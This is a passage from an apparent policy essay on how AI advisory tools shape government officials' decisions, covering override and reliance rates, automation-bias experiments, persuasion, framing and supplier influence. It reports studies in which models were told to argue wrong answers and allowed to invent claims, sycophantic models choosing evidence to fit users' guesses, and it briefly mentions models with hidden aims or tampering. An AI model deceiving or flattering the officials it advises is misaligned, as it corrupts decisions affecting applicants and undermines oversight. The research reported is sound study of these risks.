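The tool changed 90 outcomes in Office A and none in Office B, where officials kept to their own view every time and independently agreed with the tool in 970 cases. Someone who saw only the override rates would miss this difference and might accuse both offices of rubber-stamping.

If nobody who agrees with the tool at first departs from it later, the relationship is:

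override rate = initial disagreement rate × (1 − reliance rate)

For Office A this gives 12% × 25% = 3%, and for Office B 3% × 100% = 3%. A low override rate can therefore mean that officials rarely disagree with the tool, that they usually give in when they do, or some mixture. The finding in SCHUFA that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" has the same ambiguity. It shows that scores and outcomes matched, but loan officers who had studied the applications themselves might have refused many of the same people. This ambiguity hardly matters when a bank refuses everyone below a cut-off, but it matters a great deal when a caseworker reads the file.

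Neither rate measures whether the advice was good. Suppose a careful review of Office A's 120 disagreements finds that the tool was right in 70 and the official in 50. If officials switched in 65 of the 70 and in 25 of the 50, the advice corrected 65 mistakes and caused 25 new ones. The overall reliance rate of 75% would then combine a rate of 93% when the tool was right with a rate of 50% when it was wrong. The office would be making fewer mistakes overall, but 25 people would have received wrong decisions in cases where the official's initial judgment was right.

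### Recording a view before the advice

Agencies can usually calculate an override rate from their ordinary records, which contain the recommendation and the final decision. They can't calculate a reliance rate from these records, because an official who changes her mind to match the recommendation produces the same record as one who agreed from the start. Asking her afterwards isn't a good substitute, because once she has read a persuasive recommendation, she may sincerely believe she would have reached the same conclusion anyway.

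She therefore has to record a view before she sees the advice, and the system should lock that entry so she can't revise it. The view can be short, for instance "refuse, fairly confident, doubts about the dates", but it must come from the evidence itself. If she forms it after reading an AI summary, the tool has already influenced her supposedly independent opinion.

Recording a first view takes time, and officials may write anything in the box if they know that a recommendation is coming. Asking for a first view in only a random sample of cases would save time, and managers should not use the entries to assess individual officials. Recording a view may also make officials more likely to stick to it, in which case the sample would underestimate how much they rely on the recommendation in ordinary cases. An agency could check for this by comparing final decisions in the sampled cases with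 those in similar cases where nobody recorded a first view.

Summaries and searches don't recommend anything, so officials have nothing to override. An agency can instead withhold the tool in randomly chosen cases and see whether officials grant claims at a different rate or cite different evidence. A difference would show the tool's influence, even if no official noticed it.

### Questions to ask of a tool

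An institution that wants to know whether its tool advises or decides can ask a series of questions based on the legal tests and the two rates. It should ask them in this order, because the early ones take little work to answer and may make the later ones unnecessary.

1. **Does the output take effect unless someone stops it?** If the system sends the letter by itself, or after a time limit for objections, it is making the decision.
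2. **Does a fixed rule turn the output into a result?** If every score of 400 or more leads to a refusal, the person applying the rule has nothing left to decide. Whoever chose the cut-off made the policy, and the tool applies it to each case.
3. **Can the official really reject the output?** She needs authority, competence, access to the evidence and enough time, and must not suffer for disagreeing. If any of these is missing, the institution should treat the output as a decision until it has fixed the problem.
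4. **Can someone explain the result to the person affected?** The official should be able to give her own reasons, and either the institution or its supplier should be able to explain the output. Otherwise the gap that worried the court in SCHUFA is back.
5. **How often do officials switch, and how often are they right to?** This requires a sample of recorded first views and a review of the disagreements.
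6. **Do officials with the tool decide differently from officials without it?** This question is essential for summaries, searches and drafts, which have no override rate.

An institution can answer the first two questions from the system's design, and it should answer the rest in a trial before it relies on the tool. No single reliance rate suits every tool, so the institution should also choose in advance what rate would worry it, because a manager who has already paid for a system will be tempted to accept whatever rate results.

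An output that passes all six is advice in the sense used here. It may still be bad advice, or advice on a question that people ought to settle without it.

### Cases the questions leave open

Suppose a tool is right 99% of the time and officials know it. When they disagree with the tool, they nearly always switch to its answer. This is sensible, and they can explain why they do it. Volokh would see no problem, since the results are excellent. Someone who thinks a defendant is owed a judgement from an equal would say that the official has stopped judging, however good her reasons for trusting the tool. Both would be looking at the same reliance rate but would disagree about whether it matters.

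Responsibility is also hard to locate when advice passes through several people. For example, an AI tool suggests a pattern to an intelligence analyst, she includes it in an assessment, an editor shortens the assessment, and a briefer mentions one sentence of it to the president. Each of them may be free to reject what they receive, but if the analyst almost never does, the tool's suggestions in effect determine the agency's conclusions. Even a perfect record of the president's independence would not reveal this. The institution would have to ask the questions separately at each step, including whether the person knew that AI had produced part of the material.

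In a parliament, many people share each decision, and members often vote with their party whatever they think of a bill. Recording their first views would therefore show little about AI's influence. Members might also reasonably refuse to record them, because opponents could use their unfinished opinions against them.

The rates are least useful for the most serious decisions. An office that handles 1,000 claims can estimate how its staff respond to advice, but a president who faces one nuclear crisis provides at most one observation. Exercises can provide more observations, but people may be more or less willing to disagree with the computer when they know that no missiles are real. For such decisions, an institution has to rely mainly on the questions about design, authority, time and access, which it can answer before the crisis begins.

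## Whether people catch bad advice

An official with full authority to reject a tool's output can still sign a wrong decision because she didn't notice the error. Experiments suggest that people miss a lot of bad advice, but do much better when they soon learn whether earlier advice was right. Most participants were students answering questions with known answers, so the evidence about working officials is much weaker.

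### Cadets, civilians and enemy aircraft

The best military evidence comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026). In May 2025, they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, which trains many of the US Army's officers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. To match the cadets, they limited the public group to people from a larger sample of 9,000 who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

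Participants had to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. In most rounds they gave a first answer, saw a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst, and then kept or changed their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random. The instructions described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

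For accuracy, Kahn and colleagues looked only at the five easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

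The first two rows describe the same behaviour with different denominators. The 9.0% is 143 mistakes in 1,592 rounds. The 702 people each had five easier rounds with a 4 in 9 chance of AI advice, so they should have received advice, right or wrong, in about 1,560 rounds. The 1,592 therefore almost certainly include rounds with correct advice, in which nobody could follow wrong advice. About half the advice was wrong, so leaving out the rounds with correct advice roughly doubles the rate. The statistical model leaves them out, using 870 rounds from both groups and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. Its higher figures better measure how often people follow an AI system when it is wrong.

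The 45% is harder to interpret. For the public, it represents 718 of 1,592 rounds. If the advice was right in about half of those rounds, people rejected good advice about 90% of the time (718 of roughly 796 rounds), which is implausible. The researchers probably counted someone as following advice only if she changed her answer, so a participant who was right from the start and kept her answer was recorded as rejecting advice she agreed with. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. It therefore only weakly supports their finding that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups.

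Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI may have helped the cadets do better, though they say they can't prove it. There is some reason to doubt this, because in their model neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted who followed wrong advice. Skill at the task may matter more. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public only 52%, barely better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. A gap between the groups remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

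There is better evidence that cadets considered relevant information about the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when the instructions said it was still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Neither group treated the AI system very differently from the human analyst, which suggests that going back to human advisers wouldn't solve an agency's problem with bad advice.

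Cadets are not serving officers, and looking at a wing for ten seconds is very different from deciding whether to strike. The two surveys were also three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because the task needs no knowledge of technology, but many people's experience of AI changed a great deal between 2022 and 2025. No agency would keep a tool that was wrong half the time, so the results may not apply to one that is usually right.

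The experiment also tested only one kind of automation bias. Participants could change an answer only after seeing a recommendation, so the experiment couldn't measure how often people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A caseworker makes this mistake when an AI summary leaves out an applicant's month in detention and the caseworker doesn't notice. It is probably harder to avoid than accepting a bad recommendation, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

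### Advisers that can argue

Unlike an aircraft label, a language model can answer objections for as long as its user keeps raising them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how people's trust changes over several such conversations. In the first two of their four experiments, psychology undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that has since been withdrawn.

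The researchers told the model to argue for a particular answer as effectively as it could, and allowed it to make things up. The model was right in all of the first four conversations for one group of participants, in half of them for a second group, and in none for a third. The fifth conversation showed how far each group would still follow the model.

Feedback largely determined whether students caught bad advice. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two advisers were equally persuasive. After four conversations, students without feedback apparently still could not tell that an adviser was always wrong, even though these were questions on which they had felt most confident.

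Even feedback didn't make people very careful. In the last conversation of the first experiment, 61% of participants adopted the answer of an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row. The figure is this high partly because the researchers picked a question about which each participant was especially unsure. They calculated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Still, participants knew that this adviser was poor, rating its reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, against 4.1 for the reliable one.

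Across all three groups, average confidence on that last question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% afterwards, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%, so a manager could not have judged whether these students were right by asking how sure they were.

In a later experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%, unlike the cadets and civilians in the aircraft task, who treated the two about the same. Conversation may explain the difference. Jones and colleagues also found that talking to the model persuaded people much more than a bare statement that "the correct answer is A".

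An asylum caseworker knows far more about her subject than these students knew about physics, and her department hasn't told its model to deceive her. But the students who did well got clear feedback within minutes, while she may wait months for the result of an appeal, and an applicant she wrongly accepts has no reason to appeal.

Models can point out weaknesses in the evidence, but current ones often fail to do so when someone asks them what to do. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google six scenarios about organisations adopting generative AI. Each scenario described a correlation that was not enough to establish a cause. Depending on the model, 91.7% to 100% of replies included suitable warnings when the request was for academic scrutiny, compared with 6.7% to 18.3% when it was for practical advice on the same data.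 A minister is much more likely to ask for practical advice, so one who relies on the model to point out weak evidence may get no warning before she acts.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

People may also show selective adherence, which means they follow advice when it agrees with what they already believe, including a prejudice, and question it when it doesn't.

Participants in two Dutch survey experiments saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. There was no evidence of automation bias in either experiment. But in the second one, participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and the source of the prediction made no significant difference.

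Human review may not protect against a biased tool, because reviewers may catch fewer errors about some groups than others. Suppose a tool makes errors in 5% of cases for both a majority and a minority group, but officials catch 40% of the errors about the majority and only 20% of those about the minority. After review, 3% of majority cases and 4% of minority cases are still wrong. The tool's error rate was the same for both groups, so an agency that tested only its software would miss the difference its reviewers introduced.

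### What officials do with tools at work

Interviews with frontline officials are more reassuring. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow asked them how they used algorithmic decision tools. Most often they combined the tool with their own judgement. The next most common response was to ignore it, and they rarely just deferred to it. If that is typical, governments may be losing more when officials ignore good advice than when they follow bad advice.

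But interviews are a poor way to detect automation bias. An official who missed an error because the tool hadn't flagged it doesn't know she missed it. Snow's results are better evidence of aversion, which people notice in themselves and may be willing to defend.

Poland's experience shows that records of real decisions may reveal little about whether people catch bad advice, even though such records should be more objective. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a tool to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the tool gave every entry a score from 0 to 8. According to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. AlgorithmWatch's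 *Poland* reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third, which in practice reduced their chances of getting help.

In the government's own evaluation, which AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of local job centres called the tool useless in their daily work and 80% concluded that it should change. HIIG reports that the rules made it difficult to change a person's profile, so an override rate from these centres would mostly reflect the rules rather than staff's opinion of the tool. Low override rates in other countries need the same caution until someone has checked how hard it is for officials there to disagree.

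### How many errors remain

Catching bad advice and accepting good advice both affect the final result, and a simple formula combines them. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the tool is wrong, *c* the share of its errors that officials catch, and *w* the share of its right advice that they wrongly reject. If each case has one right answer, and an official who catches an error goes on to find that answer, then:

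final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose a tool advises officials on 1,000 cases and is wrong in 50 of them (5%). The officials catch 30% of these errors, or 15, and miss 35. They also wrongly reject 2% of the tool's 950 right answers, or 19, so 54 decisions are wrong (5.4%). If the same officials would get 80 cases wrong (8%) without the tool, it prevents 26 mistakes.

With *c* and *w* unchanged, the tool stops helping when its error rate, *e*, reaches about 8.8%, where 0.7e + 0.02(1 − e) = 0.08. That is slightly higher than the officials' own error rate of 8%, so a tool can be a little less accurate than the officials and still help them, because they catch some of its mistakes.

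If officials in the example had accepted everything the tool produced, 50 decisions would have been wrong. Their review corrected 15 of these but spoiled 19 correct ones, which raised the total to 54. Review reduces the total only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. This requires *c* to be more than 19 times *w* if the tool is wrong 5% of the time, and more than 99 times *w* if it is wrong 1% of the time. Volokh would keep a human editor only where a panel could see an improvement, so he would presumably not keep the officials' review here.

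Counting errors equally is often a mistake, however. Reviewers may be best at noticing absurd or disastrous errors, and if several of the 15 they caught involved people facing torture, catching them might justify 19 milder errors. In other settings, rejecting good advice can also be disastrous. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

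The aircraft task suggests that the 30% assumed in the example is not unreasonable. If participants were as accurate in the main rounds as in practice, members of the public started with the right answer about 52% of the time. They abandoned it in about 18% of the rounds with wrong advice, which leaves them right in roughly 34% of those rounds. The same calculation gives about 69% for the cadets. Both estimates are very rough because practice had no time limit, but they show how much *c* can vary with who checks the advice.

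### Why better tools may get less checking

When a supplier improves a tool, *c* may well fall. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a tool that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. That research is about older tools, but the reason seems general, because someone who checks 100 outputs and finds no errors comes to think that checking is a waste of time.

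Jones and colleagues' results suggest the same. Their participants tended to rely heavily on the adviser from the start, rather than gradually coming to trust a good one, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. People see little of that evidence when a tool rarely errs, and even less in an office without feedback.

The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. A supplier will usually fix the obvious ones first, such as a summary that names the wrong country. The errors left are more likely to be plausible accounts that omit one important fact.

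Suppose an update reduces the tool's error rate from 5% to 4%, and officials respond by checking less, so that *c* drops from 30% to 10%. With *w* still at 2%, the final error rate is 4% × 90% + 96% × 2%, or about 5.5%, slightly worse than the 5.4% before the update. Once the tool's error rate falls below about 3.5%, final decisions are better than before even if officials catch none of its errors. The danger is greatest for moderate improvements, which may lead officials to check less without reducing the tool's errors enough to make up for it.

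A newer tool might link every line of a summary to the transcript or mark low-confidence passages, and either feature could make its errors easier to catch. An agency that assumes *c* will rise for these reasons should measure it again after each update.

### Which remedies work

Quick feedback has the clearest measured effect of any remedy. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, it increased the gap in reliance between a good adviser and a bad one from no useful difference to 46 percentage points. Agencies can't easily give such feedback on live cases, because the right answer arrives late or never, but they could give it on closed ones. A caseworker might spend an hour a week on old files that a panel has already examined, and learn immediately which of the tool's summaries had left something out. It is unknown whether the benefit would last through the rest of the week.

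The case for forming a view before seeing advice rests more on principle than on evidence. Participants in both the aircraft and the conversation experiments answered before they saw any advice, and many still gave up right answers for wrong ones. Forming a view first may still help, but neither experiment can show this, because neither had a comparison group that saw the advice before answering. The stronger reason to record first views is that an agency can then see who changed their answer after seeing the advice.

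Telling people to be careful isn't enough either. Jones and colleagues warned everyone that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically, but without feedback, students still could not tell a bad adviser from a good one. This is discouraging for rules that aim mainly to make overseers aware of automation bias. More substantial training might do better. The cadets' results are a reason to test it, but not yet evidence that it works, since cadets differ from the public in many other ways. An academy could find out by giving half of a new class the AI course a term earlier than the rest and testing both halves in between.

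How the tool presents its output probably matters too. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs push users to engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. When Okumura used a follow-up prompt asking the model to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, suitable warnings returned in 71.4% to 100% of cases. The prompt takes almost no effort, so it is worth using. But warnings were appropriate in all six of his scenarios, so the experiment can't show whether the prompt also produces warnings where the evidence is sound. He also didn't measure what readers did with the models' answers.

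Planted errors are false outputs that an agency inserts on purpose to see whether staff notice. In theory they address the main reason *c* would fall, because staff who check will find errors more often and the agency can give feedback immediately. They could also make staff suspicious of good advice and so raise *w*. None of the experiments described here tested them, so an agency should introduce them as a trial. It would have to remove every planted error before it could affect anyone's case.

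Whether a second reader helps depends on what happens when the two readers disagree. The table assumes the same tool as before and two readers who work independently, each catching 30% of errors and wrongly rejecting 2% of correct advice.

| Rule | Wrong advice followed, per 1,000 cases | Right advice rejected, per 1,000 cases | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 35 | 19 | 5.4% |
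| Two readers, either can reject the advice | 24.5 | 37.6 | 6.2% |
| Two readers, both must reject the advice | 45.5 | 0.4 | 4.6% |

Letting either reader reject the advice catches the most bad advice but produces the most errors overall, because it also doubles the opportunities to reject good advice. Requiring both to agree on a rejection produces the fewest errors and adds little work, since the second reader needs to see only the 34 cases in which the first rejected the advice. The better rule depends on which error does more harm. An agency might reasonably let either reader reject the tool's recommendation to refuse asylum, even though this would lead to more mistaken grants. It might require two analysts to agree before dismissing the tool's warning of an attack. Real readers are also less independent than assumed in the table, because two people with the same training tend to miss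 the same things.

### Field data that would settle the question

An agency could answer most of these questions by measuring *e*, *c* and *w* separately. It would take a random sample of finished cases and ask experienced people to decide them again from the complete file, without seeing the tool's output or the official's decision. Comparing the reviewers' decisions with both would show when the tool was wrong, when the official followed it and when she wrongly departed from it. For summaries, the reviewers would list the important facts that were missing, then check how many of them the official found for herself. Cases on which the reviewers often disagree have no agreed right answer, so the agency should leave them out of the error count and report how common they are.

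The more accurate the tool, the more cases an agency has to review to estimate *c*. Estimating a *c* of about 30% to within five percentage points either way takes around 320 errors by the tool. That means reviewing some 6,500 cases if the tool is wrong in 5% of them, and about 32,000 if it is wrong in 1%. Planting 320 errors in closed files would avoid the need for such large samples, although staff may be more alert in an exercise than in ordinary work.

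The agency should report the figures separately for each group of applicants to detect selective adherence. It should repeat the exercise after each major model update. It could also assign remedies at random, so that some teams get weekly feedback or a second reader and others continue as before.

If the results showed that officials with enough time and access to the evidence caught most serious errors and rejected little good advice, Green's claim that people can't reliably do what oversight rules expect would look much weaker for that kind of work. If officials caught almost nothing even under good conditions, the agency could no longer cite their signatures as a safeguard. It would have to show that the tool is accurate enough to use without that safeguard, or stop using it for those decisions.

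## How an adviser shapes a judgement before the decision

Suppose a justice minister asks an AI system how to reduce a backlog of criminal trials. It lists three options: more judges, longer court hours and more generous plea deals. It sets out the evidence on each and recommends longer hours. Her officials check the recommendation, agree that it is the best of the three and approve it. A fourth option, to stop prosecuting some minor offence, never comes up. A check on the recommendation can't reveal the omission, because longer hours were the best option on the list.

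Upstream influence is an adviser's effect on which facts, options and questions reach the decision-maker. In asylum cases, an agency can measure some of this influence by having reviewers compare the adviser's summary with the complete transcript. When an adviser gives a minister a list of ways to shorten a backlog, officials can't check for omissions in the same way, because no complete list exists.

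### Which facts reach the decider

One-sided summaries move opinions, though usually not by much. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on publicly debated health issues. Each page had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. Attitudes moved towards the summary's side by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. Only summaries that stressed harms clearly moved support for related policies, by 0.23 standard deviations.

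A summary can shape an official's judgement without containing anything false. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model told to give only accurate information still raised people's belief in conspiracy theories somewhat, apparently by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out the context. An official who checked each line of a summary like that against its source would approve it.

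An agency can also slant its own tool by accident. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) found that language models' legal summaries include different facts, and favour different parties, depending on the role the prompt assigns. An interior ministry that sets up its tool to "assist the department" may therefore get case summaries that favour the department.

Political slant often comes from selecting what to include. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists forms of this, such as giving a policy's costs without its benefits, or presenting a movement's most extreme members as typical. Staff could use the list to check an AI summary of a public debate, but they would still have to decide what a fair balance is, and people with different politics will disagree about that.

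Reading the underlying material seems to help people revise a judgement formed from an AI summary. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people judge four Amazon products from an AI summary and from customers' reviews. Whichever source they saw first anchored their judgement, and only the reviews could displace an existing anchor. Participants said the reviews were more helpful, and often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them. This supports the Home Office's rule that caseworkers read all the evidence, although a few product reviews take much less time to read than 50 pages of transcript.

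### The list of options

The closest experimental evidence on options comes from people writing with an AI assistant. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Whenever they paused, an assistant based on GPT-3, a much older model, suggested how to continue. The researchers had set the assistant to be either positive or critical about social media.

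When writers saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were 3.97 times as high. For a topic that would otherwise appear in 20% of essays, that is a rise to about 50%. When the researchers counted only text that people had written themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high, which would take the same topic from 20% to 29%. These correlations do not strictly establish cause, but interviews with 19 other writers suggest how suggestions influence an essay. Some took up an idea they had not thought of, while others rejected a suggestion and then wrote a paragraph arguing against it. The writers felt in control because they could refuse any suggestion, although they did not choose which ones they saw.

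People who write with a biased AI assistant can still hold its opinions after they finish writing. In an experiment with 1,506 people, described in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), those with a biased assistant were twice as likely as unassisted writers to produce a paragraph agreeing with it. They were also more likely to hold that opinion afterwards, according to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two later experiments with 2,582 people, in which attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The issues included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, so the effect extends to questions people feel strongly about.

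Even an AI assistant with no political slant may reduce the number of options a minister considers. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) argues that models concentrate on typical ideas, and that reading these makes it harder for people to come up with others they could have thought of themselves. *FocusGen* (2026) cites two studies that fit this. In one, designers using AI image generators produced fewer and less varied ideas than those using traditional sources of inspiration. In the other, access to a language model improved each person's creative work but made different people's ideas more alike. Both studies looked at creative work rather than ministerial decisions, but a minister loses very little by thinking of her own options before asking for the AI's list.

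A scoring tool narrows the options even earlier. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, points out that when a system measures need by predicted cost, it has already helped define what the decision is about. An official can then choose freely among cut-off scores without asking whether cost was the right measure.

### Wording that reads as certainty

AI systems can now be more persuasive than professional persuaders, at least by text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. AI moved them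 4.6 points further. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, and its effect on real donations to charity was more than three times theirs.

Most of this advantage seems to come from the number of claims. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held them to human message lengths and typing speeds, they made about 12, and their lead over debaters given extra coaching disappeared. Emphatic language doesn't explain the result, because the AI systems used less of it than the human persuaders. They also used fewer hedges. A reader who gets 37 relevant claims in a quarter of an hour may well assume that the case is thorough, and she has no time to check it.

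Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that students became far more confident after talking to an AI adviser without becoming more accurate.

Those systems had instructions to persuade, which a government tool normally wouldn't have, but this may matter less than one would hope. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI with no persuasive goal that offered relevant facts and counterarguments reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.6 points, about as much as one that was trying to persuade them. An AI instructed to persuade without evidence reduced it by only 3.8 points. This is encouraging because it suggests that evidence is what changes people's minds, but it also suggests that an agency can't remove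 a briefing tool's influence by telling it to be neutral.

People also tend to leave fluent drafts unedited. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults gave their views on political questions and then received AI-written paragraphs meant to express them. They were told to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they edited only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly lightly. The rate stayed below 30% even when the model had received only a score for how strongly they agreed and had to supply all the reasons itself. An official could easily sign an AI-drafted explanation of her decision in the same way, without editing it to reflect her own reasons.

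### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user already seems to think. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain why it could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. After seeing evidence *d*, such a person updates her belief in a hypothesis *h* by Bayes' rule:

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

This works if *d* comes from the world. If the AI picks *d* because it fits her guess, the evidence will look favourable whether or not the guess is true. Suppose someone is trying to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 and thinks "numbers that go up by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely. She guesses the first, and the AI offers 8-10-12. If she treats that sequence as independent evidence, and it is ten times as likely under her guess as under the other rule, she will be about 91% sure she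 is right. But she has learned nothing about which rule is true, because the AI chose the sequence to fit her guess.

Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out a rule for number sequences. The rule was "even numbers". Of those who saw randomly chosen even sequences, 29.5% found it. Of those who got their examples from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with its default behaviour, only 5.9% did, yet they became more confident in their answers. When GPT-5.1 was instructed to flatter people, 11.8% found the rule, which was no worse than the default. This suggests that the choice of examples does more damage than a friendly tone.

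*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against worrying about sycophancy. Its 1,500 participants were given tasks drawn from a set of 30, such as dividing money or forecasting share prices. They said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the task with an AI before choosing. The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and made answers slightly more accurate where a correct answer existed. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that these conversations would push people further apart.

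A deliberately more sycophantic version lost this benefit, but didn't leave people significantly further apart than those who had no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models. Their AI was about as sycophantic as the average, and newer models weren't clearly more sycophantic than older ones.

The two results can be reconciled by looking at how much opposing evidence the user sees. If an AI gives 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones, nearly four in ten still oppose the user, and some of those will be new to her. In the number game, the AI could supply only examples that fitted the guess. A minister who asks what she should consider is probably closer to the first situation, and one who asks for evidence that her plan will work is closer to the second.

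*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that sycophantic replies made people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else. But as Conlon and Schwardmann note, the study compared these replies with ones designed to avoid sycophancy, so it can't show whether people would have done better with no AI.

### One model in many offices

Suppose 20 immigration offices meet the same unfamiliar kind of claim. If each has its own adviser, who independently gets such claims wrong 10% of the time, two offices will be wrong on average, and the chance that at least half are wrong is below 1 in 100,000. If all 20 use one model with the same error rate, the average is still two, but only because there is a 10% chance that every office is wrong. Such an error often comes to light when one office grants what another refuses, which wouldn't happen if every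 office made the same error.

Buying from several suppliers helps only if their models make different mistakes. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026), six models, all now behind the leading ones, chose between a safe option and a risky one. Every model chose the safe option less often, by 27 to 79 percentage points, when the wording described losses instead of gains. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) covered 82 models. They chose a particular option 4.3% of the time under one wording and 68.8% of the time under a logically equivalent one, but the shift varied a lot between model families. A second model is therefore worth consulting, but its agreement with the first is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same wording may have swayed both.

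### Losing the skill to check

An AI adviser may also change which skills officials practise. Bhat and colleagues describe a shift from asking "What do I think about this?" to "Do I agree with this ..." The writers in their study took about 31% of their text from the AI but finished only 7.5% faster, partly because they spent so much time evaluating suggestions. An official who works like this for years gets much more practice at judging suggestions than at noticing what they leave out.

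The evidence that skills decline is much thinner. Bhat and colleagues cite a study that found weaker neural connectivity in people writing with a language model than in people writing without one, but it measured them during the task and doesn't show that anyone lost an ability. Conlon and Schwardmann cite work suggesting that AI can raise productivity in the short run while reducing later gains, which is closer to the worry about officials. An agency could test this directly by comparing how staff who trained before the tool arrived and similarly experienced staff who trained with it handle the same closed files without it.

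Loss of skill also makes the other effects harder to reverse. If a department discovers that its model has been leaving out the same kind of evidence for five years, it needs people who can still do the work unaided.

### Influence for the supplier

Whoever trains a model decides which sources it learns from, which answers count as helpful and which arguments it declines to make, often without thinking of these as political choices. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this gives suppliers power even when everyone has equal access to their models. If both sides of a debate use the same system, its supplier can favour one side by deciding which positions the system will argue for. They add that cheap, capable advocacy could also help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents.

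A single conversation probably gives a supplier little lasting influence. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an official who consults the same model every morning renews the effect before it fades. A supplier can also change the advice in thousands of offices with one update, perhaps without intending to. A model with hidden aims, or one that someone has tampered with, could also affect decisions in any of these ways.

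### Human advisers frame and flatter too

These influences predate AI. Civil servants have always known how to present the option they favour between two unworkable ones, and aides soon stop giving bad news to a minister who dislikes it. Human aides also have careers to protect and sometimes a future employer in mind. It is therefore fair to compare an AI adviser with the adviser it replaces. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that even a flattering AI can leave people better informed than they would be on their own.

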